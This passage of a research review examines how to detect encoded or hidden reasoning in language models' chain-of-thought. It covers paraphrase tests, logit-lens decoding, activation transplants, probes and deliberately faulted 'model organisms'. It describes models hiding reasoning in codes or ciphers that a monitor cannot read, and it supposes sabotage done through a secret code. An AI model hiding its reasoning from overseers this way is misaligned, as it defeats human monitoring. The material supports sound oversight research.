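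gap = (*R*₁ − *R*₀) − (*S*₁ − *S*₀)

A positive gap means the trace helps the suspected model more than it helps the outsider. The gap was between 27 and 52 points for the six loan codes, including the two content-based codes that rewording had hardly affected.

Unfamiliar style can also distort this test's results. With one of the formatting codes, the trusted model's accuracy was 48%, because the summaries were longer and more hedged than those it had learned from. When it first rewrote each summary in its own style, its accuracy rose to 65% and the gap shrank. A less capable trusted model would also produce a gap, so Anwar and colleagues recommend repeating the comparison with several models.

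The gap also served as a training signal for a better paraphraser. The model being tested had to track a coin, and it used substitute words for heads and tails. The paraphraser was rewarded for shrinking the gap and penalized for changing the model's answer. Ordinary rewording is meant to scramble a code, but this paraphraser learned to translate it, and it nearly closed the gap, mostly by making the traces more useful to the trusted model.

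### Silent reasoning passes the test

If a model has silently worked out the coin's final state, it will give the same answer however anyone rewords its paragraph. The same is true if the paragraph is a rationalization, or if it records the states in a code that the model never reads back. Unchanged accuracy after paraphrasing is evidence that the model doesn't depend on a code in the wording, but it doesn't show that the trace contains the reasoning, so a monitor reading the trace could still learn nothing about how the model reached its answer.

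Replacing the trace with filler of the same length helps to separate these cases.

| Accuracy with filler | Accuracy after rewording | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Holds | Holds | The model can reason silently, whatever the trace contains |
| Falls | Holds | The model uses the ordinary meaning, or a code that survived |
| Falls | Falls | The model uses a code in the wording, or the rewording removed useful content or changed the style |
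| Holds | Falls | The new text distracts or misleads a model that didn't need the trace |

Roger's experiment had the second result. An early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet did badly with counting or empty traces and well with reworded ones, which is fairly good evidence that it solved those problems mostly through the ordinary meaning of its words. The steganographic gap similarly distinguishes silent reasoning from steganography. If the suspected model does just as well without the trace, *R*₁ − *R*₀ is close to zero, and the model does not need a code.

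### Tests on newer models

Anthropic has continued to use Roger's method. Anwar and colleagues report that Anthropic applied it to Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and that no other frontier developer had publicly reported an evaluation designed to rule out encoded reasoning. According to Sheffield and colleagues, the system card for Claude Mythos, Anthropic's report on its evaluations of the model, describes the same comparison. A base model did about equally well after training on Mythos's original traces and on reworded ones.

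Sheffield and colleagues take this as a sign that current models are robust to some kinds of rewording when they are also trained on it. They note that this differs from rewording a model's reasoning while it works. They consider it unclear how well current models would cope with that and encourage developers to measure it. They also suggest spot checks in which another model rewords a model's traces. If a model had to reason carefully in a secret code to sabotage research papers, the rewording should noticeably change its work. Such checks could miss a model that used a code only once, on a rare occasion when the stakes were high.

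Paraphrase tests become less informative as models solve more problems without written reasoning. GPT-6 Astra does so well on competition maths with only counting filler that the words of a trace could add at most 11 points. A paraphrase test on those problems would therefore probably find little loss in accuracy, even if Astra's traces were full of encoded reasoning. A better test would use problems that Astra rarely solves without written reasoning, such as the KenKen puzzles.

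## Reading the model's internal states

The tests described so far change a prompt or a trace and measure what the model does next. When they reveal no hidden code, silent reasoning becomes a more likely explanation, but the evidence for it is only indirect. Researchers with access to the model's activations can look there for the missing steps. If they find the coin's state in the activations at a row of dots, they have positive evidence that the model worked it out without writing it down.

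Researchers would learn less from finding "tails" in the activations at the garden paragraph's tokens. The model needs that value in its activations to choose wording B, so the value would be there whether the model later read the paragraph or only wrote it. To tell these cases apart, researchers need text that can't vary with the value, or a way to change the activations without changing the text. *Reading Between the Dots* uses both methods.

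### The logit lens and the key-value cache

A network normally converts only its final layer's activations into scores for the next token. The logit lens, which comes from a 2020 blog post by a writer called nostalgebraist, applies that conversion to an earlier layer. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) gives the calculation as

*z* = RMSNorm(*s*) *W*

where *s* is the list of activations at one position in one layer, RMSNorm rescales them to a standard size, and *W* is the matrix the network uses at the top to score every token in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens in *z* often name something the network is working on. Suppose the question involves Mozart's age at death. If "35" scores highest at a dot partway up the network, the network has probably retrieved the age.

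The key-value cache holds the part of the activations that later tokens can use. At each layer, the network computes two lists of numbers for every position, a key and a value. Attention uses the keys to set a weight for each earlier position, then combines the values using those weights. The keys and values don't change as the text grows, so the software stores them. Anything the network computed at a dot can reach the answer only through that dot's cached keys and values.

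### Values above the dots

In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks tested two large open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, on four kinds of problem. The models had to answer immediately after either the question or some filler, such as dots or counting. These are the accuracies without filler and with filler that helped.

| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
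| One-fact addition | Mozart's age at death plus 93 | 54% to 72% | – |
| Two-fact addition | Atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21% to 24% | 27% to 36% |
| Letter position | Last letter of the capital of Haryana, an Indian state | 61% to 70% | 69% to 75% |
| Equations | 2*cad* − 29, where *cad* = 2*bec* − 21 and *bec* = 50 | 31% to 61% | 18% to 36% |

Kimi K2 received an easier version of the equations. The task requires no recall, so the model has to compute every intermediate value from the numbers in the prompt. In the example, it has to double 50 and subtract 21 to get 79, then double 79 and subtract 29 to get 129.

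Brauer and colleagues then applied the logit lens at each dot. In two-fact addition, the first atomic number was easiest to read from DeepSeek V3's internal states early in the filler, and the second one later. The sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. Among problems the model got right with ten dots, the correct number scored higher than any other whole number at the best combination of layer and position in 79% of problems for the first atomic number, 58% for the second and 88% for the sum. The best place to read the first number was the label "Filler:", just before the dots.

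When the model gave a wrong answer, both atomic numbers were usually still readable, but the sum almost never was. The model had retrieved the two facts but failed to add them. No test on the text could have revealed this, because the dots look the same in either case.

When DeepSeek V3 wrote out its steps for the equations, each value appeared in the activations right before the model wrote it. With filler dots, the values were instead spread over many positions and appeared at successively higher layers, in the same order as when the model answered without filler. This fits the theory that filler lets a network do more in parallel but doesn't lengthen its chain of steps. However, the evidence is only a visual comparison on one task, as Brauer and colleagues acknowledge.

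### Decoding without knowing what to look for

It's easy to find "35" in the activations if you already know that Mozart died at 35, but an auditor usually wouldn't know which value to look for. Brauer and colleagues therefore also built a procedure that starts from the activations alone. They applied the logit lens at every filler position in the upper half of the network, then subtracted each token's average probability across all the problems to remove tokens that score highly whatever the question is. They added up the remaining scores and gave the top 50 tokens to a judge, either Claude Haiku 4.5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. The judge had to guess which numbers or things the model had been working with, without seeing the question or the model's answer.

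One list began with the Chinese word for boron, and its top ten tokens also included "Neptune", "93", "5", "Np" and "Californ". Boron is element 5 and neptunium is element 93. Their sum, 98, is the atomic number of californium.

The table shows how often the intermediate value was among the top two relevant tokens, and how often it was among Sonnet's top two guesses. In two-fact addition, both numbers had to be in the top two.

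| Task and model | Without a judge | With Sonnet as judge |
|---|---|---|
| One-fact addition, DeepSeek V3 | 84.8% | 94.3% |
| Two-fact addition, DeepSeek V3 | 35.2% | 82.3% |
| Two-fact addition, Kimi K2 | 74.1% | 90.0% |
| Letter position, DeepSeek V3 | 66.9% | 92.7% |
| Letter position, Kimi K2 | 62.4% | 90.2% |
| Equations, DeepSeek V3 | 82.1% | 82.6% |

These percentages also cover only problems the model got right. A capable judge might also supply numbers that weren't in the list. To check for this, Brauer and colleagues replaced the two true numbers with random ones and kept the element names, and Sonnet's success on DeepSeek V3 fell from 82% to 39%. When they kept the numbers and removed all the words, it fell to 36%. So the judge mostly used the names to pick out the right numbers from the list, though the 39% suggests that it sometimes worked out a number from a name. The judge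 added almost nothing on the equations, which had no names to use.

### Exchanging the activations and keeping the dots

This shows that the values are present at the dots, but the model might compute them there and never use them. To test whether it uses them, Brauer and colleagues transplanted the cache from one problem to another.

Suppose the target question asks for Mozart's age at death plus 93, and the donor question asks for Elizabeth I's age at death plus 93. The correct answers are 128 and 162. Each question is followed by the same hundred dots. The researchers run the model on both, then replace the target's cached keys and values at the dots with the donor's, at every layer. The model then answers the target question. The prompt's text hasn't changed, so if 162 becomes more likely, the information about Elizabeth must have come from the donor's keys and values.

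They did this with 500 pairs of questions. The donor's answer moved from 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible next tokens. It ranked first in 13% of pairs, so the model gave the donor's answer. This share rose to 22% among pairs where the model had answered the donor question correctly and the target question wrongly.

The transplant swaps the activations and leaves the text unchanged, whereas putting an old trace under a new question swaps the text and makes the network recompute the activations. A code in the text can't explain the transplant's result, because the donor's dots would have to differ from the target's, and they are identical.

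Most transplants didn't produce the donor's answer. On the equations, the donor's answer rose in rank from 236th to 15th, but the model's answer changed in only 35% of 409 pairs and became the donor's in 6%. When the answer changed, it usually became a number that was wrong for both questions. This is probably because the transplant replaces only part of what the model is using. The target question's cached activations stay in place, and the model can still attend to them directly when it answers. In one of DeepSeek V3's middle layers, the answer position gave 3% to 4% of its attention to the question when there was filler and about 16% when there wasn't. The model may therefore combine the donor's value from the dots with something from the target question, and the result needn't match either correct answer.

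A finer version of the experiment showed that the logit lens had identified where the model stored the numbers it went on to use. In two-fact addition with 50 dots, the first atomic number was readable at 12 of the 53 filler positions. Brauer and colleagues used pairs of questions that differed only in that number. Transplanting all 53 positions moved the donor's answer up 70 places, and transplanting only those 12 moved it up 65. Transplanting the other 41 moved it up 12 and never produced the donor's answer. For the second number, 16 positions accounted for 85% of the effect.

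The transplant result doesn't necessarily conflict with what Baherwani and colleagues found in Qwen3-235B, where filler helped just as much when the filler couldn't attend to the question, because the two experiments used different models and answer different questions. The transplant shows that DeepSeek V3 uses what it stores at the dots, but not that this is the only reason the dots improve its accuracy.

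The researchers supplied the dots in all these experiments. They also let Kimi K2.5, a later model trained to reason in writing, write its own filler when solving the equations. It followed the format in 71% of attempts. In those attempts, its accuracy was 29% without filler, 39% with 25 dots and 46% with 25 counting tokens. A model that chooses how many dots to write could use the number as a code, but the researchers left out the 7% of attempts in which the number was wrong.

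### Answers that are readable before the trace reaches them

Unlike filler dots, the words in a real trace vary with the question. Boppana and colleagues compared what an outside reader could conclude from a partial trace with what they themselves could read from the model's activations. They trained a probe, a small classifier that takes a network's activations as input, to predict the model's own final answer to a multiple-choice question. Probes that used the activations at a single token did little better than chance. The probe that worked combined the activations from all the positions so far.

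In 215 of 522 cases on MMLU, the probe's confidence in DeepSeek-R1's final answer was at least 90% throughout the trace. On a question about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the probe's confidence in option B was over 90% before the model had written anything. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times.

Boppana and colleagues also measured the difference between how fast the probe's and the outside reader's accuracy rose during the trace, where zero means they rose at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, the harder set. For GPT-OSS 120B, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so this model's traces lagged behind its activations even on hard questions.

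Some of the traces on easier questions did matter to the answer. On a question about Python 3, the probe first predicted an answer that would be right in Python 2. Its prediction changed when the difference between the two versions came up in the trace. More generally, traces in which the probe was confident throughout contained fewer than half as many signs of reconsidering per step as the others.

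A confident early prediction from a probe suggests that the trace is a rationalization, but it doesn't prove that the model had already decided. The probe might detect an answer that the model leans towards but could still abandon. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) distinguishes a readable final answer from a signal of what the model is about to write. It also describes a study that used a different kind of lens and found that precise answers became readable only one or two steps before the end.

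As with the dots, changing the activations gives stronger evidence. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) reports that, before a model wrote any reasoning, simple probes could predict whether it would use a tool, with over 90% accuracy for both models on both benchmarks. Pushing the early activations towards or away from using the tool influenced the decision. This fits the finding by Datta and colleagues that a model's choice of tool almost never changed during its trace. However, the probes' accuracy fell noticeably once the model began to reason, so the early signal may have changed form, or the decision may have been less settled than it looked.

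### An explanation of addition that doesn't match the calculation

A probe can show that an answer is present, but not how the network computed it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a more readable substitute for part of the network, made of 30 million features that each tend to respond to a recognizable concept. They mapped which features influenced which others on a given prompt, and tested the map by suppressing or swapping features in the original model.

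For example, the model can complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The map contained steps from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, as well as a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento", so it had been using an intermediate step that was not in the text.

They also asked the model for 36 + 59, and it correctly answered 95. The map showed two calculations running in parallel. One estimated that the sum was near 92, and the other worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it had got the answer, the model replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. People learn this method at school, but the researchers found no sign that the model had used it.

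Searching that explanation for a code would not reveal how the model got its answer. The model had already answered when it wrote the explanation, and the method it used was in its activations. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that a model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and that it learns to add through a separate process.

Another of their examples shows how a hint can shape a trace. The model had to multiply the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly, by 5. The user claimed to have got 4. The map showed the model working backwards: it divided 4 by 5 and wrote the result, 0.8, as though it had calculated the cosine. When the researchers changed the user's answer, the trace changed to reach the new one. When the problem instead needed the square root of 0.64, which the model could calculate, it reached the correct answer whatever the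 user suggested. The hint experiments could show only that a hint had changed the answer, but the map also shows part of how the model reached it.

The method has large gaps. It doesn't explain why the model's attention went to the user's answer. Lindsey and colleagues say that it gives them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try. They chose their published examples from those successes, and they picked these problems with a good idea of what they would find.

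### A model trained to write in cipher

The activations can also help when the trace really is encoded. Fang and Marks (2025), in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, trained a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 to write its reasoning in ROT-13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places along. Its final answers stayed in English. By the stricter definitions of Schulz and colleagues, this is encoded reasoning but not steganography.

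The model answered 72% of 50 questions correctly. Each question described a famous person and asked for the capital of the state where that person was born or died. The model's enciphered traces usually named the right person and state. As the model wrote each enciphered word, the logit lens often decoded the English word from the middle and later layers, most reliably around layer 58. The model was apparently still working in English and converting to the cipher in the layers near the output.

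Fang and Marks then decoded whole traces without using the cipher. They kept the tokens that the lens read with enough confidence at layer 58, and a small language model turned these into readable paragraphs. For a question about the president in 1905, the raw transcript included "figure out capital city state where US president 190 was born". A larger model compared the paragraphs with the true reasoning and rated them well above a baseline of unrelated traces.

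The logit lens recovers plain values both from a model that writes dots and from one that writes in cipher. Finding "Albany" in the activations shows that the model had reached Albany, but not whether the enciphered word affected what came next. Fang and Marks noticed that the model was more often right when its trace spelled the state's name accurately. This is consistent with the model reading its own cipher but doesn't prove it, because a model of this size may be able to answer two-step questions in its activations alone. The decoded transcript would help settle this, because it shows which words to corrupt in an error-injection test.

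A code that a model developed on its own might be harder to read. Here the researchers trained the model on enciphered copies of its original English reasoning, using a light form of fine-tuning that may have left its internal use of English mostly intact. They expect that a code learned through reinforcement learning could be more complex and match English words less closely.

### Missing values and unused ones

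These methods need access to the activations, which companies don't provide for their closed models. Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether GPT-6 Astra's activations contain the name of Belgrade's airport before the model answers a question about the airport's namesake. Developers can do this work themselves, as Anthropic did with Claude 3.5 Haiku, but outsiders then have to rely on their reports.

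The experiments with dots also used problems whose intermediate values are numbers or names, so that the researchers could check what they decoded, but an intention to deceive may not correspond to any single token. The logit lens also can't detect computation in attention patterns or in activations that don't line up with the vocabulary, and a model trained to hide from it might do its computation there.

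Failing to find a value is weak evidence that the model didn't use it. In the equations DeepSeek V3 solved, the starting number was among the top five decoded numbers only 22% of the time, compared with 95% for the main intermediate value. The model needed the starting number to get any further, but it could take it from the question, so it didn't need to keep it at the dots.

A value can also be readable even if the model doesn't use it to produce the answer in the way an auditor would expect. On the two-fact problems that DeepSeek V3 got wrong, Sonnet still recovered both atomic numbers 84% of the time. DeepSeek V3 hadn't added the numbers on those problems, though an auditor who saw both might reasonably conclude that it had.

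## Tests on models trained to have a known fault

Researchers can train a model to have a particular fault, so that they know the right diagnosis in advance and can measure how often a test gives the wrong one. They call such models "model organisms", after the fruit flies and mice that biologists study. If an ordinary model writes a vague paragraph and then answers correctly, there is no independent record of whether it reasoned without writing the steps down or encoded them in the paragraph. A researcher may run every available test and conclude that it reasoned silently, but can't find out how often those tests lead to the wrong conclusion.

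Anwar and colleagues used this approach when they planted codes in loan summaries. In *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) planted three different faults in copies of one model and tested whether three simple scores could distinguish them.

### Four versions of one model

They started with OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open-weight reasoning model, and three kinds of puzzle. The first asks for the smallest number of swaps that would make a string of 0s and 1s alternate, or −1 if that is impossible. (The string 10001111001110 has eight 1s and six 0s, so its answer is −1.) The second involves counting business days and shifting dates. The third asks for the area of the largest island, or connected block of 1s, in a grid. They chose these puzzles because a different model, Qwen3-4B, solved 15% to 18% of them without a trace and at least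 92.5% with one.

For each puzzle, they fine-tuned four versions of OLMo on 5,000 examples, each with a question, a trace and an answer. The healthy version learned from correct traces in plain words. The post-hoc version learned from the same traces, but its prompts also gave the correct answer and asked for plausible reasoning to support it.

The encoded version learned from traces in which words from a fixed codebook replaced the digits and the main technical words. In the island puzzle, for example, "salmon" stands for 2 and "reef-span" for area. The prompt contained the whole codebook and a worked example.

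The internalized version learned to write about the wrong puzzle and then give the right answer. For example, a question about a binary string came with reasoning about a calendar, and a calendar question with reasoning about islands. If this version still solves the puzzle, its trace is filler and the reasoning is unverbalized.

### Three scores

Liu and colleagues have the model write a trace and an answer, and record the probability *p* of that answer given the trace. They then change the trace and measure the probability of the same answer again. The answer doesn't have to be correct.

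For necessity, they remove the trace and tell the model not to reason, which gives *p*ₙ. For paraphrasability, GPT-4o-mini rewords the trace, which gives *p*ₚ. For substantivity, they replace the trace with one about another puzzle, which gives *p*ₛ. The scores are:

- necessity = (log *p* − log *p*ₙ) / −(log *p* + log *p*ₙ)
- paraphrasability = (log *p*ₚ − log *p*) / −(log *p*ₚ + log *p*)
- substantivity = (log *p* − log *p*ₛ) / −(log *p* + log *p*ₛ)

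The logarithm of a probability is negative, so the minus sign makes the denominator positive and every score lies between −1 and 1. Suppose the model gives its answer with probability 0.9 with the trace and 0.1 without it. The natural logarithms are −0.105 and −2.303. Their difference is 2.197 and their sum is −2.408, so necessity is 2.197 / 2.408, or 0.91. If rewording the trace had lowered the probability from 0.9 to 0.1, paraphrasability would be −0.91.

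Each version should produce its own pattern of scores.

| Version | Necessity | Paraphrasability | Substantivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Positive | Near 0 | Positive |
| Encoded | Positive | Negative | Positive |
| Internalized | Positive | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| Post-hoc | Near 0 | No prediction | No prediction |

The internalized version should have positive necessity if the model needs the trace's token positions for computation, because removing the trace also removes those positions. A model that can solve the puzzle while reading the question would have near-zero necessity, like a model that rationalizes.

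The paper's text contradicts this table on encoded reasoning. The text predicts high paraphrasability scores because rewording breaks the code, but under the formula, a broken code gives a negative score. The table is almost certainly the intended version, since the paper's other predictions agree with it. The paper also sometimes calls the last score "substitutability", which is confusing because a trace that can be freely substituted scores near zero.

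To compare versions, they use Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. They subtract the faulty version's average from the healthy version's, so *d* is positive when the healthy version scores higher, as it does when its paraphrasability is near zero and the encoded version's is negative. They calculate *d* before training and at four checkpoints during training.

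### Results on the three puzzles

On all three puzzles, the score intended for each fault detected it. As training went on, the post-hoc version diverged further from the healthy version in necessity, the encoded version in paraphrasability, and the internalized version in substantivity.

Some of the signals were less stable. On the island puzzle, the paraphrasability signal for the encoded version was clearest early in training and then faded. For substantivity, *d* between the encoded and healthy versions should be near zero, because both depend on their traces. At the last checkpoint it was still positive on the calendar puzzle and slightly negative on the island puzzle. Liu and colleagues suggest that this signal may need longer training to settle, and they recommend measuring the scores throughout training.

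Another possible reason is that some versions stopped solving the puzzles. This is their accuracy before training, when the model had only the version's prompt to follow, and at the last checkpoint.

| Version | Binary strings | Calendar | Largest island |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 97% to 97% | 95% to 91% | 97% to 99% |
| Encoded | 92% to 94% | 85% to 87% | 96% to 61% |
| Internalized | 92% to 98% | 90% to 11% | 92% to 48% |
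| Post-hoc | 100% to 99% | 97% to 98% | 98% to 100% |

On the calendar puzzle, the internalized version got 93% at the first checkpoint and 16% at the next. It probably began by reasoning about the calendar despite its instructions, and then learned to write about islands and lost the ability to answer. By the end it did no better than Qwen3-4B had without any trace. A guessing model gives much the same answer after any irrelevant trace, so its substantivity will be near zero. The score correctly shows that the content of the trace doesn't matter, but on this puzzle there was hardly any internalized reasoning to detect.

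The binary strings are a better test. If the internalized version was writing about calendars when it got 98%, it was solving the puzzle without writing out its reasoning. That is plausible, because the answer depends only on the number of 1s and the number of characters out of place. A network can count these in parallel, as it can with coin flips.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the encoded and internalized versions were hard to train without losing accuracy, and that this may partly explain the unexpected scores. Anyone using substantivity to look for silent reasoning should first check that the model answers correctly.

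The scores were also small. On the calendar puzzle, the necessity scores of all four versions stayed within about 0.2 of zero. They reached only about 0.35 on binary strings and 0.5 on islands. In the signature table, a necessity score near zero is a sign of rationalization, so someone who had only the healthy version's calendar score could easily have diagnosed a fault. The scores may be small partly because Liu and colleagues selected the puzzles using Qwen3-4B, and OLMo may depend less on its trace.

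The paraphrasability scores were smaller still. In a check with two paraphrasing models and two ways of rewording, the encoded version's scores averaged between −0.020 and −0.048, with standard deviations of 0.043 to 0.059. A score in that range means that an answer's probability would fall from 0.90 to about 0.89. If the healthy version's scores averaged zero with the same spread, and both sets followed a bell curve, a random encoded trace would score below a random healthy one only 63% to 72% of the time. An average over many traces could still reveal the code, but a single trace's score is weak evidence of it. That counts against the paper's suggestion that developers could use the scores to detect problems while a model is in use.

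### What the scores reward

The necessity score equals (*r* − 1) / (*r* + 1), where *r* is the ratio of log *p*ₙ to log *p*. Because the score depends only on this ratio, it is very sensitive to small changes in probability when the model is nearly certain.

| Probability with the trace | Probability without it | Necessity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
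| 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

If a model's chance of giving the answer falls only from 0.99 to 0.95, it hardly needs its trace, yet its necessity score is twice that of a model whose chance has halved. This is partly reasonable, because the first model becomes five times as likely to give a different answer, which matters if it has to be very reliable. But most people would not take that to mean the trace is necessary. The other two scores use the same formula, so a slightly clumsy paraphrase can also produce a large negative score if the model was nearly certain to give the answer to begin with.

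The post-hoc version is likely to be in this sensitive range. Its prompt contains the answer, so its probabilities with and without the trace are probably both close to 1, and the difference between 0.999 and 0.99 would make a rationalized trace look essential. Reporting both probabilities alongside the score would make such cases obvious.

### How well the planted faults match real ones

The post-hoc version still has the answer in its prompt when the researchers remove its trace. The necessity test therefore measures whether a model that has been told the answer can repeat it without reasoning, and it would be surprising if it couldn't. A model that rationalizes on its own isn't given the answer, so it has to work it out silently, and do so again when the trace is removed. Its necessity score would depend on its latent reach, which the post-hoc version doesn't test.

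Liu and colleagues say that the reasoning can't contribute to the answer because the answer comes first. That doesn't quite follow, since the model was trained on correct traces that lead to the same answer and could be getting the answer from the trace as well as the prompt.

The substantivity test also changes the prompt. All three faulty versions receive the internalized version's prompt, which asks for reasoning about another puzzle, presumably so that the inserted trace fits the instructions. The post-hoc version therefore loses the answer it had been given, so if its answer becomes less likely, that may have nothing to do with the trace. The encoded version loses its codebook at the same time as its coded trace.

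The encoded reasoning in this experiment is unreadable, but the encoding is not concealed. A reef-span of salmon in a puzzle about grids would look odd to a monitor immediately, even without measuring any probabilities. The scores have not yet been tested on a code that looks like ordinary reasoning.

It is also uncertain whether paraphrasing by GPT-4o-mini broke the code. The paraphraser might change "salmon" to "fish" and destroy the number, or it might leave the word alone because it is a plain noun. The small scores would be consistent with most of the code words staying in place. A paraphraser that can't follow the text might also damage the reasoning itself, and the healthy version doesn't control for that because its traces are easy to follow. Von Recum and colleagues had GPT-5.1 check samples of their paraphrases, and it judged 92% to 98% of them equivalent to the originals. Liu and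 colleagues report no such check. Because they knew the codebook, they could have corrupted single coded numbers, as Schulz and colleagues did, to test more directly whether the model was reading its own code.

A reader can also see the fault in the internalized version. Ashuach, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) make this point about traces borrowed from another problem in *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?* They also trained models to compute silently while writing a plausible justification. Those traces are harder to monitor and more like the ones people mistake for steganography.

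### Models without a planted fault

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a trace may pass all three tests and still be unfaithful in some other way. They also note that removing or replacing a trace gives the model text unlike anything it saw in training, which may disturb some model families more than others. They try to control for this by comparing each faulty version with a healthy version of the same model, but they concede that nobody can verify that the healthy version is healthy.

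The comparison works well in their experiment, but it is hard to repeat on a finished model. A developer could compare the model with an earlier checkpoint, though any difference might be due to improved capability. An outside evaluator would usually have no version without the fault to compare it with, and would have to interpret the raw scores alone.

Tests of related scores on ordinary models give reasons for caution. *FaithCoT-Bench* is a collection of traces from four such models that people labelled as faithful or unfaithful. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) used these labels in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* to evaluate a score computed by deleting one step of the trace at a time and averaging the resulting changes in the answer's probability. A faithful trace should score higher because the answer depends on its steps.

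The score usually ranked unfaithful traces above faithful ones. Angdembay and colleagues tested it on 633 traces from two small open-weight models. It ranked a random faithful trace above a random unfaithful one 35% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Among traces that ended in correct answers, the faithful ones averaged 0.230 and the rationalizations 0.405.

Their explanation is that a model that has really solved a problem can work out the answer again when a step is missing, while a rationalization is more tightly tied to its answer. Necessity removes the whole trace, so this result doesn't refute it, but necessity could be similarly misleading because a capable model might write an honest account of its working and still be able to answer without it.

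The labels are judgements by people who couldn't see what caused each answer, so the score might be right in some of the cases where the two disagree. However, Angdembay and colleagues also found the reversal in traces where they had changed the answer themselves by adding a hint that the trace didn't mention.

Checking whether the answer was wrong identified unfaithful traces better than the deletion score did, even with the score's direction reversed, because 69% of the traces labelled unfaithful ended in wrong answers. GPT-4o-mini, which rated the traces without being told the right answers, ranked pairs correctly 78% of the time. It did better on traces with correct answers (83%) than on those with wrong ones (68%).

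*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) also found a reversal when it compared two models whose traces should differ in faithfulness. The two models' scores differed clearly on every measure, but a necessity measure based on blocking the model's attention ranked them in the wrong order. Measures based on entropy and on the answer's sensitivity to small changes ranked them correctly.

Researchers can also create a known cause without training a model to write bad traces. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) edits facts stored in the model so that one explanation should fit the edited model better than another, then checks whether each faithfulness measure scores that explanation higher. The test depends on the edit having worked, which the paper judges indirectly from the probability the edited model assigns to each explanation. The paper recommends rewording text rather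 than making changes that leave the model with unnatural text.

How researchers produce the fault seems to matter a great deal. Angdembay and colleagues instructed seven models to answer first and then justify the answer, much as the post-hoc version of OLMo does. They trained probes to recognize these rationalizations from the models' activations, but the probes couldn't identify the traces that people had labelled unfaithful. In some models, probes could identify those traces if they were trained on answers changed by a hint that the model didn't mention, so hints may produce a more realistic fault than instructions do.

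## Published claims of hidden reasoning, re-examined

No one knows in advance whether an ordinary model reasons through a hidden code, so other researchers have to repeat the experiment with the missing controls to check a claim that it did. Schulz and colleagues did this for the only report they knew of in which a subtle code made a prompted model more accurate on a hidden task.

### A gain of three and a half points

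In *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* (2025), Zolkowski and colleagues took small gains in GPT-4.5's accuracy as a sign of encoded reasoning. As Schulz and colleagues describe the study, the model had to track an orientation through 3, 5, 8 or 12 moves while answering an unrelated question. Its final answer was right 72.1% of the time with no request to encode anything, 75.6% when the prompt told it to record each state in the first letters of its sentences, and 75.5% with a scheme based on word counts. With 300 questions at each length, each gain is only about twice its standard error if the sets of answers are independent, so luck was a possible explanation from the start.

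OpenAI has since retired GPT-4.5, so Schulz and colleagues used seven models with similar scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. All seven came out within seven months of GPT-4.5. The replication kept the original prompt template and sample sizes but took the unrelated questions from another collection and changed the answer format.

Both sets of encoding instructions also described the task in ways the baseline prompt did not. One specified which running count goes with which state, and the other listed the states and worked through an example move. A model that ignored the code could still have done better because it understood the task better. Schulz and colleagues therefore added a matched baseline, which is the original baseline prompt plus the extra task description.

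| Model | Original baseline | Matched baseline | First-letter scheme | Word-count scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 58.0% | 65.4% | 70.0% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5-nano | 49.4% | 53.5% | 57.9% | 54.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 61.2% | 67.6% | 66.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 50.9% | 54.5% | 45.9% | 51.4% |
| Kimi-K2 | 61.3% | 65.1% | 59.6% | 63.0% |
| Mistral-Medium-3 | 60.9% | 55.5% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
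| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.5% | 60.8% | 50.9% | 55.3% |

Schulz and colleagues write that the original effect recurred in two of the seven models, Qwen3-235B and GPT-5-nano. The correct count appears to be three, because their figures show that DeepSeek-V3-0324 also made a statistically significant gain of 5 points over the original baseline with the first-letter scheme. That gain disappears against the matched baseline, so the miscount doesn't affect their conclusion.

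Restating the task, without asking the model to encode anything, raised accuracy by 3.6 to 8.3 points in six models and lowered it by 5.4 points in Mistral-Medium-3. The word-count scheme didn't reliably beat this matched baseline in any model, so the extra description accounts for the scheme's whole apparent advantage. The first-letter scheme beat the baseline by 4.7 points in Qwen3-235B and 4.4 points in GPT-5-nano. In three other models, trying to use the first-letter scheme lowered accuracy by 5.5 to 9.8 points.

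### The part of the gain that survived

Schulz and colleagues retested the two remaining models with about 1,000 samples at each length. The first-letter scheme still beat the matched baseline, by 5.3 points in Qwen3-235B and 3.7 points in GPT-5-nano. The larger sample was needed because results at individual lengths had varied a lot. At five moves, for example, GPT-5-nano's gain fell from 11.7 points to 7.0.

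Zolkowski and colleagues had found that the gain faded as the sequences got longer, and took this as an early sign of steganographic reasoning. GPT-5-nano showed a similar pattern, though the trend was too weak to rule out chance. Qwen3-235B's gain instead grew from 2.9 points at three moves to 8.3 at twelve. A model that kept track of the states in its text should gain most on long sequences, so on this evidence alone Qwen3-235B would look like a good candidate for encoded reasoning.

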